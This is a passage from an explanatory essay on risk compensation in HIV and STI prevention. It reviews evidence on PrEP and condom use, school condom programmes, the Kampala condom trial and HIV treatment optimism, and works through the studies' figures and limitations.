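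Two newer meta-analyses found results in the same direction as the 2018 one. EATG's *Meta-analysis finds rise in overall STI incidence following PrEP initiation*, a summary from a European organisation of people affected by HIV, describes a 2024 analysis of 23 studies with 11,776 participants. The pooled effect of starting PrEP was 1.31 for chlamydia, 1.17 for gonorrhoea, 0.99 for syphilis and 1.15 for all STIs combined. The overall increase is smaller than in 2018, and chlamydia again accounts for much of it.

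The newest analysis is less informative than its size suggests. *Global incidence of chlamydia infection and HIV pre-exposure prophylaxis* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a review in the 2026 volume of *AIDS Reviews*, pooled 24 studies with 67,810 PrEP users. It put the incidence of chlamydia at 46.9% before PrEP (interval 40.4–53.5%) and 51.8% after at least six months on PrEP (43.4–60.2%). The intervals overlap heavily. The paper gives a p-value below 0.001 for each figure, but those tests show only that each percentage differs from zero, not that the two differ from each other. Zhou and colleagues warn that more frequent testing may have raised the second figure.

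### How frequent testing distorts the count

PrEP users return to the clinic about every three months for an HIV test and a new prescription, and many have STI tests at the same visit. In a 2017 survey in Portland, Oregon, which Kumar and colleagues cite, 92% of men on PrEP had been tested for STIs in the past year, compared with 60% of other men. For rectal tests, the figures were 69% and 26%.

More frequent testing can raise the number of diagnoses even if behaviour stays the same, because many infections cause no symptoms and eventually clear unnoticed. Suppose that 30 of every 100 men catch rectal chlamydia during a year, at an even rate, that none of them has symptoms, and that an untreated infection lasts four months. About 10 men are infected at any moment, so a single annual test finds about 10 infections. Tests every three months find all 30, three times as many, because each infection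 lasts longer than the gap between tests.

Researchers can avoid this by comparing the share of tests that come back positive, but that can bias the result the other way. In the example, 10% of annual tests are positive but only 7.5% of quarterly tests are, because men are treated after each positive test and the next one finds only infections from the past three months. Traeger and colleagues compared positivity where they could, so more frequent testing is unlikely to explain the increase they found in rectal chlamydia, and may have made it look smaller than it was.

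Researchers can also adjust for the number of tests, as the PROUD investigators did. The best option is to test everyone on the same schedule, whether or not they take PrEP, as two studies described below did.

More testing may also reduce disease, because men who are treated sooner have less time to infect others. *Trends in HIV incidence between 2013–2019*, which followed 1,162 men from English sexual health clinics, is consistent with this. The share who had used PrEP in the past year rose from 2% to 43%, and the share who had recently had condomless sex with two or more partners rose slightly, from 38% to 41%. But the share reporting a bacterial STI in the previous three months fell from 20% in 2015 to 9% in 2018. Testing may not be the reason, because group sex also fell by almost half over the study, and the men who kept answering questionnaires may have been more careful than those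 who stopped.

### Australia as a whole community

Studies of PrEP users don't cover people who don't take it, but Australia has surveyed its gay communities since 1996. The UNSW Centre for Social Research in Health runs the surveys with community organisations, which recruit men at gay venues and events, at sexual health services and online. Different men answer each time, so the surveys can track change in the community but not in individuals.

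Martin Holt and colleagues analysed 32,048 responses from 2014 to 2019. *Fewer condoms, but more safer sex*, from the HIV news service aidsmap, reports their results for men who had casual partners. NSW Health's *NSW HIV Strategy 2021–2025 Annual Data Report 2025* gives figures from the Sydney survey up to 2025. Each man appears in one row of the table, according to what he did with casual partners in the previous six months.

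| Percentage of men with casual partners | Australia 2014 | Australia 2019 | Sydney 2016 | Sydney 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No anal sex | 18 | 15 | 16.7 | 12.1 |
| Always used condoms | 45 | 23 | 42.5 | 10.1 |
| Condomless sex, on PrEP | 0.7 | 31 | 3.6 | 54.1 |
| Condomless sex, HIV-positive with undetectable virus | 4.8 | 5.8 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| Condomless sex, HIV-negative or untested, not on PrEP | 30 | 25 | 30.7 | 17.5 |
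| Condomless sex, HIV-positive with detectable virus or no treatment | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

Men in the first four groups have some protection against passing on or catching HIV, since people whose treatment keeps the virus undetectable do not transmit it. Together, these groups grew from 68% to 75% of men nationally between 2014 and 2019, and from 68% to 82% in Sydney between 2016 and 2025, even though condom use fell sharply over the same years.

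The table also shows that, in the national survey, PrEP replaced condoms far more than it replaced sex without any protection. Condomless sex on PrEP grew by about 30 percentage points, while consistent condom use fell by 22 points and condomless sex without PrEP fell by only 5. The balance in Sydney was somewhat better by 2025, when consistent condom use had fallen by 32 points and condomless sex by HIV-negative or untested men without PrEP had fallen by 13.

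We can use the Sydney figures to estimate crudely how the risks of HIV and gonorrhoea changed. If condoms and PrEP each cut a man's risk of catching HIV by 90%, the average risk among the men surveyed fell by about a third between 2016 and 2025. PrEP gives no protection against gonorrhoea, so if condoms also cut that risk by 90%, the average risk of gonorrhoea rose by about three quarters. The direction of these changes is more reliable than their size, because the survey groups men who skipped a condom once with men who never use them, and the calculation ignores changes in how many partners carry either infection.

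One of the studies in the 2018 meta-analysis was a small PrEP project in Victoria, Australia. Over a year, the share of participants who tested positive for an STI rose from 12.3% to 29.5%, and the men used condoms less with both regular and casual partners. aidsmap's *Gay men get less HIV but more STIs after starting PrEP* calls the STI increase an outlier among the eight studies that compared STIs.

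New HIV diagnoses, however, fell. NSW Health counted 211 in New South Wales in 2025, 11% fewer than in 2024 and the lowest number on record outside the years affected by COVID-19. That year, 19,710 people in the state received PrEP through the national subsidy scheme, up from 14,474 in 2020. According to *Progress towards the UNAIDS 2030 HIV prevention target in New South Wales*, PrEP use among men who reported high-risk behaviour had already risen from 3% in 2015 to 67% in 2020.

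PrEP does not explain all of the fall in HIV infections, because treatment for people with HIV also prevents infections and improved over the same period. The drop from 2024 to 2025 is weak evidence. Diagnoses fell by 26, but 18 of these were among people who reported heterosexual exposure, and diagnoses among men who have sex with men fell only from 159 to 151. Public sexual health clinics also gave these men 14% fewer HIV tests, largely because a major clinic changed its record system, so some infections may have been missed. About half of the overseas-born men diagnosed had probably caught HIV abroad. The long period of low diagnoses alongside very low condom use is better evidence. If the fall in condom use had cancelled the benefit of PrEP, HIV should have become more common in Sydney.

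The surveys overstate HIV protection across the country because they deliberately recruit men involved in gay social life. *Variations in HIV Prevention Coverage* reports that in suburbs where fewer than 10% of residents are gay, the share of men with some protection rose from 68.9% in 2017 to 73.7% in 2021, but remained lower than in gay neighbourhoods.

### Men who did not take PrEP

In 2006 Cassell and colleagues worried that news of a protective method would make people who weren't using it less careful. In 2018 aidsmap reported that condomless sex had become more common in Australia since PrEP arrived, even among men not taking it.

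In the later surveys, the group having condomless sex without PrEP shrank, which seems to contradict this, but the whole population of men without PrEP shrank too. Among men who either always used condoms or had condomless sex without PrEP, the share always using condoms fell from 60% in 2014 to 48% in 2019. In Sydney it fell from 58% in 2016 to 37% in 2025. These percentages are approximate because some of the men who always used condoms also took PrEP or had HIV.

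The fall in condom use among men without PrEP has two possible explanations. These men may have become less careful, perhaps because condoms had gone out of fashion or because HIV seemed less threatening. Or the most careful men may have switched from condoms to PrEP, so that the men still without PrEP were those who had never used condoms much, and none of them had changed his behaviour. Both explanations could be true, and only a study that follows the same men over time could separate them.

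Even if men without PrEP became less careful, they may have been responding to a real fall in risk. In 2019, 34% of the men having condomless sex without PrEP said they often had casual sex with men who were on it, and 15% said the same of men whose virus was undetectable. A partner who takes PrEP reliably is very unlikely to have HIV. Unlike the people Cassell and colleagues had in mind, these men got some protection from their partners' medication. But they had to trust what their partners told them, and had no protection of their own if that information was wrong.

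### Populations where infections did not rise

Mesner, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *HIV Pre-exposure Prophylaxis Does Not Increase Gonorrhea and Chlamydia Incidence*, followed 397 young Black and Hispanic men in Los Angeles. All were tested for gonorrhoea and chlamydia every six months, whether or not they took PrEP, and many went on and off it during the study.

The men took more risks while on PrEP, reporting 2.51 more condomless partners over the following six months than when they were off it (interval 1.51 to 3.51). Those already on PrEP at the start had averaged 8.2 such partners in the previous six months, compared with 3.3 among the others, so simply comparing the two groups would have overstated the effect. Mesner and colleagues adjusted for each man's earlier number of partners, but some men may have started PrEP because they expected to have more.

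Yet the rate of gonorrhoea and chlamydia was 0.75 times as high on PrEP as off it (interval 0.45 to 1.27). Mesner and colleagues suggest that routine testing may have counteracted the extra exposure. The men had more than twice the odds of getting an STI test outside the study when they were on PrEP, which could shorten infections in their social circle. The extra testing could also have caused the study to miss infections, because a man who caught chlamydia in February and was cured at a clinic in March would usually test negative at his study visit in June. The study therefore gives good evidence that condomless sex increased, but weaker evidence that these infections did not. None of the 17 men who caught HIV reported taking PrEP at the time or at the visit just before.

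Women in Kenya showed less sign of change. Mukasa, Kinuthia and colleagues (2026), in *Oral preexposure prophylaxis use and the risk of bacterial sexually transmitted infections*, followed 650 women at family planning clinics around Kisumu, all of whom met the national criteria for PrEP. Over a year, 19.2% of those who started PrEP at enrolment had chlamydia or gonorrhoea, compared with 18.9% of those who declined it. After adjustment, the relative risk was 1.11 (interval 0.76 to 1.61). The researchers stored urine samples from both groups and tested them after the study ended, so more frequent clinic visits could not inflate the number of infections in the PrEP group.

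The women had little condom use to give up, since about 90% had not used a condom the last time they had sex. This hardly changed during the year in either group. Women who started PrEP were more likely to report a new partner during follow-up (relative risk 1.54, interval 1.01 to 2.37), but selection, rather than risk compensation, could explain the whole difference. At enrolment, 12% of them had reported a recent new partner, compared with 7% of the women who declined, and the adjusted model did not take this into account. The interval for STIs extends to a 61% rise, so the study rules out only a very large increase.

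A third study, *No Evidence of Sexual Risk Compensation Following PrEP Initiation* (Ortblad, Stalter and colleagues, 2019), analysed 941 couples in Kenya and Uganda in which one partner had HIV and the other started PrEP. The share having condomless sex fell from 65% to 32% in the month after starting PrEP and stayed near that level for two years, even though many couples wanted children and some felt that condoms made them less close.

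The shock of the diagnosis and the advice that followed are more likely than PrEP to have caused this fall. About two thirds of the uninfected partners had learned of their partner's HIV no more than a month before joining the study, and everyone received counselling as a couple. Among people who had known for at least three months, Ortblad and colleagues found only small declines, few of them statistically significant. But condomless sex did not increase even in these couples, who had had time to adjust and knew that PrEP was highly effective.

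Some Africans do seem to compensate. *HIV Preventive Measures' Adoption Among Men Who Have Sex With Men* (Afolabi, Arrey and Poudel, 2026) reviewed 22 studies from West and Central Africa and reports risk compensation among these men. The review did not assess the quality of the studies, so its finding is only a reason to investigate further. Still, the contrast between African men and women suggests that a person's circumstances matter more than the continent they live on. A man who already uses condoms with many casual partners can easily replace them with PrEP, while a married woman who rarely uses condoms has little condom use to give up.

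### Is less condom use a fair price?

Suppose that a group of men use condoms for 50% of their acts before PrEP and 30% afterwards, and that condoms cut the risk of HIV per act by 90%. Counting an act without a condom as 1, their average exposure per act before PrEP is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55.

Suppose condoms cut the risk of HIV by 90%, and a group of men who used them in half of their sex acts start PrEP and now use them in 30%. If the risk from an act with neither condom nor PrEP is 1, the change in condom use alone raises their average risk from 0.55 to 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.73, an increase of a third. If PrEP cuts the remaining risk by 90%, their risk falls to 0.073, 87% below where it began. It would have fallen by 90% had condom use stayed the same, so the change offset less than 4% of the benefit. But if condoms work equally well against gonorrhoea, which PrEP doesn't prevent,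 the men's exposure to it rises by the full third.

If a man who always used condoms gives them up completely when he starts the same tablets, his HIV risk stays the same and his exposure to gonorrhoea rises tenfold. His HIV risk would fall only if he took PrEP reliably enough to get more than 90% protection, and it would rise if he often forgot it.

Many HIV researchers and health departments think the change is worthwhile even if it brings more curable infections, which they think regular testing can limit. HIV needs treatment for life, whereas antibiotics can usually cure chlamydia, gonorrhoea and syphilis. PrEP also protects a man who would not have used a condom anyway, and he does not need his partner's agreement to take it. NSW Health therefore counts PrEP and condoms equally when it reports how many men are protected.

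The opposing view is that PrEP protects its users from HIV, but that their reduced condom use puts other people's health at risk. A man who accepts a higher risk of gonorrhoea may pass it to someone who has not accepted that risk, and every extra course of antibiotics makes resistance more likely. Men without PrEP may also find it harder to insist on condoms when few others use them. Supporters of PrEP often answer that HIV infections have fallen, which is true but does not address the harm from other infections.

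Most of this disagreement is about how to weigh the harms, and both sides can accept the same figures. Men who stop using condoms because PrEP makes them feel safe are compensating, even if the change leaves them better off. Whether it does depends mainly on how often they used condoms before. For men who rarely used them, PrEP prevents a great deal of HIV and adds little exposure to other sexually transmitted infections. Traeger and colleagues conclude that compensation is most prominent among men who were already taking risks, which supports offering PrEP to them first. But the Australian surveys suggest that many consistent condom users also switched to PrEP, and it reduces their HIV risk much less.

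Doctors can now reduce the added risk of bacterial STIs from lower condom use by offering doxyPEP, in which people take the antibiotic doxycycline soon after sex. Zhou and colleagues suggest that PrEP programmes may need to offer it to people with several partners, since it may reduce chlamydia, syphilis and gonorrhoea. If it halved the risk of chlamydia, the men in the first example would have a third less risk of catching it than before they started PrEP, despite using condoms less.

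DoxyPEP would then turn some of the unprotected risks of condomless sex into target risks, and could prompt its own risk compensation. A drug that halves the risk loses its whole benefit if exposure doubles. In Sydney, only a tenth of men with casual partners still use condoms every time, so any large increase in exposure would have to come mainly from more partners or more sex. The PrEP studies found little sign of either. A man who still uses condoms because he fears syphilis could increase his exposure more by giving them up, and doxyPEP removes part of his reason for using them.

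## Condom promotion in schools and among adults

Many gay men stopped using condoms once they had PrEP, but condom promotion has itself raised fears of risk compensation. Critics have predicted that offering condoms, particularly at school, will lead more young people to have sex, and that people who already have sex will take more partners once they have condoms.

An adult who switches from never using condoms to always using them cuts his risk of HIV by about 90%, so his exposure would have to rise about tenfold to cancel the benefit. But a student who would otherwise have had no sex starts with no risk, so even sex with a condom adds some. A school programme could therefore protect students who were already having sex and still do harm overall if it led enough others to start.

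Condoms also prevent pregnancy, though less reliably than the contraceptive pill. If girls stop taking the pill because their boyfriends now use condoms, pregnancies could increase without any extra sex.

### Do students who can get condoms at school have more sex?

In the 1990s a small minority of American high schools gave out condoms, mainly because of HIV. *Condom Availability Programs in Massachusetts High Schools* (Blake, Ledsky and colleagues, 2003) cites a count of 431 schools in 50 districts. Opponents argued that a school offering condoms appears to approve of sex, and Canadian bishops later made a similar argument about the HPV vaccine.

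The largest study, *Condom availability in New York City public high schools* (Guttmacher, Lieberman and colleagues, 1997), compared 7,119 students at 12 randomly selected schools in New York, which had a condom programme, with 5,738 students at 10 schools in Chicago, which did not. Students in the two cities were equally likely to be sexually active. The New York students had 1.36 times the odds of having used a condom the last time they had sex. Among students with three or more partners in the past six months, the odds were 1.85 times as high in New York as in Chicago.

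The second odds ratio suggests that the programme helped the students at greatest risk, but the programme could also have changed how many partners students had. If having condoms led careful students to take more partners, these students would have joined the high-risk group and raised its rate of condom use.

The researchers also surveyed the students only once, after the programme had started. If New York students had previously been less sexually active than Chicago students, the programme could have raised their activity to the same level, and the survey would still have found equal rates. The survey also cannot show that the programme caused the difference in condom use, because New York teenagers may already have been more worried about AIDS.

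Schuster, Bell and colleagues (1998), in *Impact of a High School Condom Availability Program on Sexual Attitudes*, surveyed students at one Los Angeles County high school just before its condom programme began in April 1992, and again a year later. The school put packets of two condoms in baskets in four classrooms and outside the nurse's office, but added no new lessons. Students did not need to ask an adult or have their parents' permission, and they took about 1,800 to 2,000 packets a month.

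The shares of boys and girls who had ever had vaginal intercourse, or had had it in the past year, did not change significantly. Among students with sexual experience, the share with three or more lifetime partners fell from 51% to 48% among boys and from 38% to 35% among girls, differences that could easily be due to chance. The share of sexually active boys who used a condom every time rose from 37% to 50%. Girls' condom use did not change significantly, perhaps because many of their partners went to other schools.

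Girls were, however, more likely in the second survey to report oral and anal sex with male partners, which does point towards more sexual activity. Schuster and colleagues suggest that girls may have become more willing to admit this after seeing that the first survey really was anonymous. They also argue that if condoms had encouraged sex, the main increase should have been in vaginal intercourse. This argument is reasonable, but it does not rule out a real increase in oral and anal sex. Boys became more likely to agree that people their age should not be having vaginal intercourse, the opposite of what one would expect if students had taken the baskets as approval of sex.

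A more serious problem is that many students did not take the second survey. The first covered 1,945 students, or 98% of those eligible, while the second covered 1,110, or 59%. For the second survey, parents had to sign a consent form, and some went to court to try to stop it. The researchers weighted the answers to match the original mix of ethnic groups, school grades and family backgrounds, but they could not adjust for sexual behaviour, because that was what the programme might have changed. Suppose that 50% of students had had sex at the time of the first survey, and that at the second the figure was still 50% among those who answered but 60% among those who were missing. The true figure would then be about 54%, a rise of four points that the survey would not show.

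The study also had no comparison school. In a national survey, the share of sexually active high-school boys who said they had used a condom the last time they had sex rose from 55% in 1991 to 59% in 1993. The rise among boys in Los Angeles was much larger, although the two surveys asked different questions.

Nine Philadelphia high schools opened drop-in centres in 1992, offering condoms, information and referrals to health services. *Does Condom Availability Make a Difference?* (Furstenberg, Geitz and colleagues, 1997) compared surveys from 1991 and 1993 and found no sign that the centres increased sexual activity. Condom use at last intercourse rose from 52% to 58%, more than in a group of comparison schools, but the rise was not statistically significant. In the schools where students used the centres most, the share who had recently had unprotected sex fell from 14% to 6%, a change that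 only approached significance. This study has the best design of the school surveys because it had both a survey from before the programme and comparison schools, but its results are too imprecise to support firm conclusions.

### Massachusetts

Blake and colleagues analyzed a 1995 survey of 4,166 students at 59 Massachusetts high schools, nine of which offered condoms. At those nine schools, 42% of students had ever had sex, compared with 49% at the other schools. Sexually active students reported an average of 2.8 lifetime partners in both groups. At the schools that offered condoms, 72% of sexually active students had used one the last time they had sex, compared with 56% at the other schools.

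Offering condoms probably did not discourage sex. Massachusetts had advised school boards to consider condom programmes in public discussions with parents, students and staff, but each district made its own decision. Districts that adopted a programme had more residents with university degrees, and may have differed in other ways that affect when teenagers start having sex. The researchers adjusted for age, sex, race and several measures of local conditions, but had no survey from before the programmes began. Existing differences between districts may therefore explain the lower rate of sexual activity, and could also explain the higher rate of condom use.

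The programmes may not have made condoms much easier to get. About nine in ten students said condoms were easy to get, whether or not their school offered them, and 39% in each group said they would be most likely to get them at school. Most of the programmes gave out condoms through a nurse or another member of staff, which may have put students off. If the programmes barely changed access, the survey provides little evidence about what would happen if condoms became much easier to get. Blake and colleagues suggest that the programmes may have worked by showing that adults approved of condoms. If so, the survey is some evidence that students can take a programme as approval of condoms without taking it as encouragement to have sex.

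Reviews of school programmes reach similar conclusions from much the same evidence. *The Effects of School-Based Condom Availability Programs (CAPs) on Condom Acquisition, Use* (2017) found only nine studies, most of them American and most with a medium risk of bias. Overall, it found that the programmes increased condom use without making sexual behaviour riskier. The UN Population Fund has also reviewed school programmes, and its researchers hope the review will persuade more governments to introduce them, according to Global Citizen's *Schools Condom Programs Could Be the Secret*. Of 100 countries that said they had a national condom strategy in 2017, only 26 provided condoms in secondary schools. American teenagers who can already buy condoms easily may respond differently from teenagers elsewhere who cannot.

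### Pregnancy and substitution

Students at the Massachusetts schools that made condoms available used them more but did not report fewer pregnancies. At both kinds of school, 12% of sexually active students had been pregnant or had got someone pregnant (odds ratio 1.0, interval 0.7 to 1.6). Blake and colleagues suspect that students at the other schools made up for their lower condom use with other contraceptives such as the pill. The table shows what sexually active students used the last time they had sex.

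| Method used | Schools without condoms | Schools with condoms |
|---|---|---|
| Condom only | 52% | 68% |
| Another method only | 21% | 10% |
| Condom and another method | 5% | 4% |
| Neither | 23% | 19% |

If condoms prevent 80% of the pregnancies that would occur without contraception, other methods prevent 90%, and using both prevents 98%, then the average risk of pregnancy is about 6% lower at the schools with condoms, because fewer students there use no contraception. Under these assumptions, substitution reduces the benefit but does not eliminate it. The share with a pregnancy would fall from 12% to about 11%, a difference far too small for this survey to detect. The equal pregnancy rates are therefore weak evidence that the programmes failed to prevent pregnancies.

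By the same calculation, a 7% rise in sexual activity, for example from 49% of students to 52%, would cancel the effect on pregnancy if the differences in contraception were entirely due to the programmes. Cancelling the effect on infections would take a 41% rise, assuming condoms cut the risk of infection by 90%, because raising their use from 56% to 72% would then lower the average risk by 29%. Dropping other contraceptives does not change the 41% figure, because they do not protect against infection. A condom programme could therefore lead to more pregnancies and fewer infections at the same time.

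### Teenage births after schools introduced condoms

Buckles and Hungerman (2018), in *The Incidental Fertility Effects of School Condom Distribution Programs*, found an increase in teenage births. They compared changes in births across American counties where teenagers gained access to condoms at school at different times or not at all, much as Jena and colleagues compared changes in STI rates among vaccinated and unvaccinated girls. Tracking changes over time is a major advantage over surveys such as the one in Massachusetts, which had no earlier figures. Birth figures also don't depend on teenagers reporting their sexual behaviour honestly.

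Access to condoms at school raised teenage fertility by about 12%, or about six extra births a year per 1,000 teenage girls in a county that would otherwise have had 50. The increase came from communities that provided condoms without requiring counselling. Where programmes required counselling, the estimated effect was zero or negative, but this estimate varied more with the choice of statistical model.

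Risk compensation could explain the increase if condoms made students feel safe enough to have more sex. But if contraception changed as it appeared to in Massachusetts, sexual activity would have to rise by about 20%, for example from 49% of students to 59%, to produce 12% more pregnancies. The school surveys have serious weaknesses, but a rise that large should have shown up in at least some of them. The survey of the Los Angeles programme, which required no counselling and made condoms very easy to get, found no significant increase in vaginal intercourse.

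Births could also rise without any increase in sex if students switched from other contraceptives to condoms, but this does not easily explain a 12% rise either. On the assumptions above, if every Massachusetts student who relied only on another method switched to condoms alone, and nothing else changed, the risk of pregnancy would rise by about 6%. Switching could explain the whole increase only if condoms were considerably less reliable than assumed. This is possible, because inexperienced teenagers may use them badly or forget them. The increase could also come from some switching combined with a smaller rise in sexual activity.

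Counselling might help with either problem, because a counsellor can teach students to use condoms correctly and advise girls to keep taking the pill as well. But communities chose whether to require counselling, and those that did may have differed in other ways. The difference between the two kinds of programme is therefore a reason to test counselling, but not yet good evidence that it prevents births.

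The increase may also have nothing to do with condoms. If communities adopted programmes because they saw teenage pregnancy becoming a bigger problem, births there might have risen relative to other counties anyway. Few districts had programmes, so unusual trends in a handful of places could affect the result. Dividing the programmes by whether they required counselling leaves even fewer in each group.

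The study is still better evidence about births than the school surveys are. The Massachusetts survey does not contradict it, because its confidence interval for pregnancy easily includes a 12% increase. The surveys are better evidence about whether students had more sex, since a rise in births could have other causes.

### Do people with condoms take more partners?

Much more research has tested condom promotion as part of broader programmes to prevent HIV. *Sexual Risk Reduction Interventions Do Not Inadvertently Increase the Overall Frequency* (Smoak, Scott-Sheldon and colleagues, 2006) combined 174 studies with 116,735 participants to test whether such programmes increase sexual activity. *Condom Interventions Do Not Lead to Earlier Sex, More Sex*, a summary by SIECUS, an American advocacy group for sex education, reports that programmes providing condoms did not affect how often people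 had sex, how many partners they had, or whether abstinent people started having sex. When programmes increased condom use, participants also had less sex and fewer partners.

The last finding is the reverse of what risk compensation predicts, but many programmes did more than provide condoms. They also explained why safer sex matters and taught people how to negotiate it or refuse sex. This advice may lead people both to use condoms and to have fewer partners, which could hide any effect of condoms in encouraging more partners. The meta-analysis is strong evidence that condom promotion combined with such training does not usually backfire. It is weaker evidence about handing out condoms alone, and about countries other than the United States, where about 80% of the studies took place.

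Other reviews agree. Noar reviewed 18 meta-analyses of programmes to reduce sexual risk. All 11 that examined condom use found a significant increase. Of the eight that examined the number of partners, three found a significant reduction, and the median odds ratio across all eight was 0.87. The meta-analyses are not fully independent, because they can include the same studies. *Systematic Review of Abstinence-Plus HIV Prevention Programs in High-Income Countries* covers programmes that encourage abstinence but also teach safer sex. In 23 trials participants reduced at least one kind of sexual risk, and no trial found a harmful effect on behaviour. UConn Today's *New Study Finds Safer Sex Education Effective* describes a meta-analysis of programmes for African Americans in which young people reduced their number of partners more than other age groups did.

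### The Kampala trial

The best-known evidence on the other side is a Ugandan study, *Increasing Condom Use Without Reducing HIV Risk* (Kajubi, Kamya and colleagues, 2005). A coin toss decided which of two poor communities near Kampala would receive an intensive condom programme. The study enrolled men aged 18 to 30, with 297 in the intervention community and 201 in the control community. Both groups received coupons for free condoms from local distributors. The control group also had a general talk about AIDS. The intervention group could attend a three-hour workshop, where nurses used a model to teach condom use and the men practised persuading reluctant partners.

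Over six months, men in the intervention group redeemed an average of 110 coupons each, compared with 13 in the control group. Only half of the men in the intervention group redeemed any, so those who did averaged about 220, or more than one a day. Each coupon was good for three condoms, and the men almost certainly didn't use all of these themselves, so the number of coupons is a poor measure of how much more often they used condoms. The share who reported using condoms consistently rose to about 60% in both communities.

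The men's reported number of partners over six months changed as follows.

| Average per man | Intervention: before → after | Control: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| All partners | 2.13 → 2.44 | 2.20 → 2.03 |
| Casual partners | 1.0 → 0.9 | 1.07 → 0.85 |

The change in the total number of partners differed significantly between the groups (p = 0.004). Kajubi and colleagues conclude that the increase in partners seems to have offset the gains from condoms. At follow-up, 32% of the intervention group reported some unprotected sex, the same as before, while the control group's figure had fallen to 22%. After adjustment for their earlier behaviour, men in the intervention group had 1.5 times the odds of unprotected sex, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

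Casual partners, which here include one-night stands and paid sex, became slightly less common in the intervention group, so the whole increase must have come from wives and steady girlfriends. This does not fit the idea that free condoms lead men to pursue casual sex, but having several steady girlfriends can also spread HIV, especially if the men stop using condoms with them.

The extra partners also account for little of the difference in HIV risk. The average number of partners with whom the men had any unprotected sex fell by 0.02 in the intervention group and by 0.13 in the control group, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.089). So the added partners were, on balance, women with whom the men always used condoms. If consistent condom use cuts the risk from a partner by 90%, exposure hardly changed in the intervention group and fell in the control group. About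 three quarters of that gap comes from the difference in unprotected partners, which could be due to chance, and the rest comes from the extra partners, whose increase was statistically clear.

A larger problem is that the coin toss assigned only two communities. Anything else that happened in one of them during those six months could have produced the difference, and surveying more men in both would not have solved this. Kajubi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out other causes. Also, 28% of the intervention group and 18% of the control group did not complete the second survey. The paper reports this difference as not statistically significant, but a standard test on its figures gives a p-value of about 0.01. If the men who dropped out behaved differently from those who stayed, their absence could have affected the comparison.

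Even if the programme led men to take more partners, feeling safer may not have been the reason. The workshops taught men how to negotiate with partners, which could have made them more confident about starting relationships. The most popular distributors in the intervention community included two footballers, so the campaign may have made sex seem more normal or attractive. The researchers did not report how likely the men thought they were to catch HIV, so they could not distinguish these explanations from risk compensation.

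Kajubi and colleagues think their result fits Uganda's success against HIV in the 1990s, which they, like Cassell and colleagues, credit mainly to people having fewer partners. aidsmap's *Condom promotion in Uganda not reducing HIV risk, study shows* cites a 2004 study in *Science* that also credited people having fewer partners and starting to have sex later. Other researchers have given condoms more of the credit. But even if having fewer partners did the most to reduce HIV in Uganda, that would not show that condoms lead people to have more partners.

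## HIV treatment and penicillin: two cases where riskier behaviour was reported

Condoms, circumcision, PrEP and the HPV vaccine all aim to stop people catching an infection. Drugs that treat an infection can also change behaviour, by making the infection less frightening. Researchers have reported riskier sex after combination treatment for HIV came into wide use in 1996, and after doctors began using penicillin against syphilis in 1943.

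### How HIV treatment could lead to riskier sex

The 1996 treatment, highly active antiretroviral therapy (HAART), combines several drugs that stop HIV from multiplying. It keeps people with HIV alive and lowers their viral load, the amount of virus in their blood, which makes them less likely to infect others.

Treatment could increase risky sex by improving health. People with HIV who would otherwise have been ill or dead live longer, feel well and have more sex. This can spread the virus, but it isn't risk compensation, because the change comes from better health rather than from feeling safer.

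Treatment could also reduce fear. People without HIV may take less care once infection is no longer likely to kill them, and people with HIV may worry less about passing it on. *Changing Risk Behaviours and the HIV Epidemic* calls this form of risk compensation "HAART optimism". It can affect people who never take the drugs.

### Do treated people have more partners?

Lakdawalla, Sood and Goldman (2006), in *HIV Breakthroughs and Risky Sexual Behavior*, argue that treatment caused part of the rise in new HIV infections in the United States. They used survey data on people with HIV. They could not simply compare treated and untreated people, because doctors tended to treat sicker patients first, and sick people have less sex.

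They relied instead on differences between states. Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes, has different eligibility rules in each state, so a poor person with HIV might get treatment in one state but not in another. Suppose that generous rules raise the share of patients on treatment from 60% to 70%, and that patients in generous states average 2.2 partners, compared with 2.0 in other states. If the rules affect sexual behaviour only through treatment, the extra 0.2 partners per patient must come from the additional 10% of patients who are treated, so treatment adds an average of two partners for each of them.

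Using this method, Lakdawalla and colleagues found that treatment more than doubled the number of sex partners. They calculate that a change this large would raise the risk of infection for people without HIV by at least 44%, and that it probably left these people worse off.

The method fails if generous states differ in some other way that affects sexual behaviour. They might have larger gay communities, where partners are easier to find. In the example, the method would multiply any such difference in the number of partners by ten. The result also applies mainly to people whose treatment depended on Medicaid rules, who were poorer than other patients. It does not show why they had more partners, and better health could explain the whole increase even if no one felt safer.

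The effect on other people depends on how much treatment reduces infectiousness. If treatment halves the risk from each partnership, doubling the number of partners offsets the whole benefit. If it cuts the risk by 96%, as a trial found in 2011, doubling the number of partners offsets about 4% of the benefit. These figures leave out survival. A treated patient who lives many more years has more time to infect someone, even if he behaves exactly as before, but it would be wrong to count his survival as a harm of risk compensation.

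### Being treated and believing in treatment

A 2004 meta-analysis by Crepaz, Hart and Marks combined 25 studies from 1996 to 2001, most of them American and mainly of gay men. It separated the effect of taking HIV drugs from the effect of believing that they make HIV harder to pass on. The table gives the median results from aidsmap's *Taking HAART not associated with sexual risk taking*.

| Groups compared | Studies | Share reporting unprotected sex |
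|---|---|---|
| People with HIV: on treatment / not on treatment | 16 | 33% / 44% |
| People with HIV: undetectable virus / detectable virus | 12 | 39% / 42% |
| People with or without HIV: believe that treatment or a low viral load reduces transmission / do not | 10 | 49% / 38% |

People treated for HIV were no more likely than others to have unprotected sex. *Modelling the Impact of Antiretroviral Therapy on the Epidemic of HIV* gives the pooled odds ratio as 0.92 (interval 0.65 to 1.31). For people with undetectable virus, it was 0.99 (0.82 to 1.21). But people who believed that treatment reduced transmission were significantly more likely to have unprotected sex, whether or not they had HIV.

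The first result and that of Lakdawalla and colleagues could both be right, though they seem to conflict. A person can double his number of partners without moving from "no unprotected sex" to "some". A simple comparison of treated and untreated patients could also hide an increase if the treated patients were sicker to begin with, or more willing to follow medical advice. The studies in the meta-analysis rarely accounted for patients' health or how long they had been on treatment.

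The result on beliefs fits risk compensation better, but people may adopt a comforting belief after taking a risk. Crepaz and colleagues raise this possibility, and two studies that followed men over time reached different conclusions.

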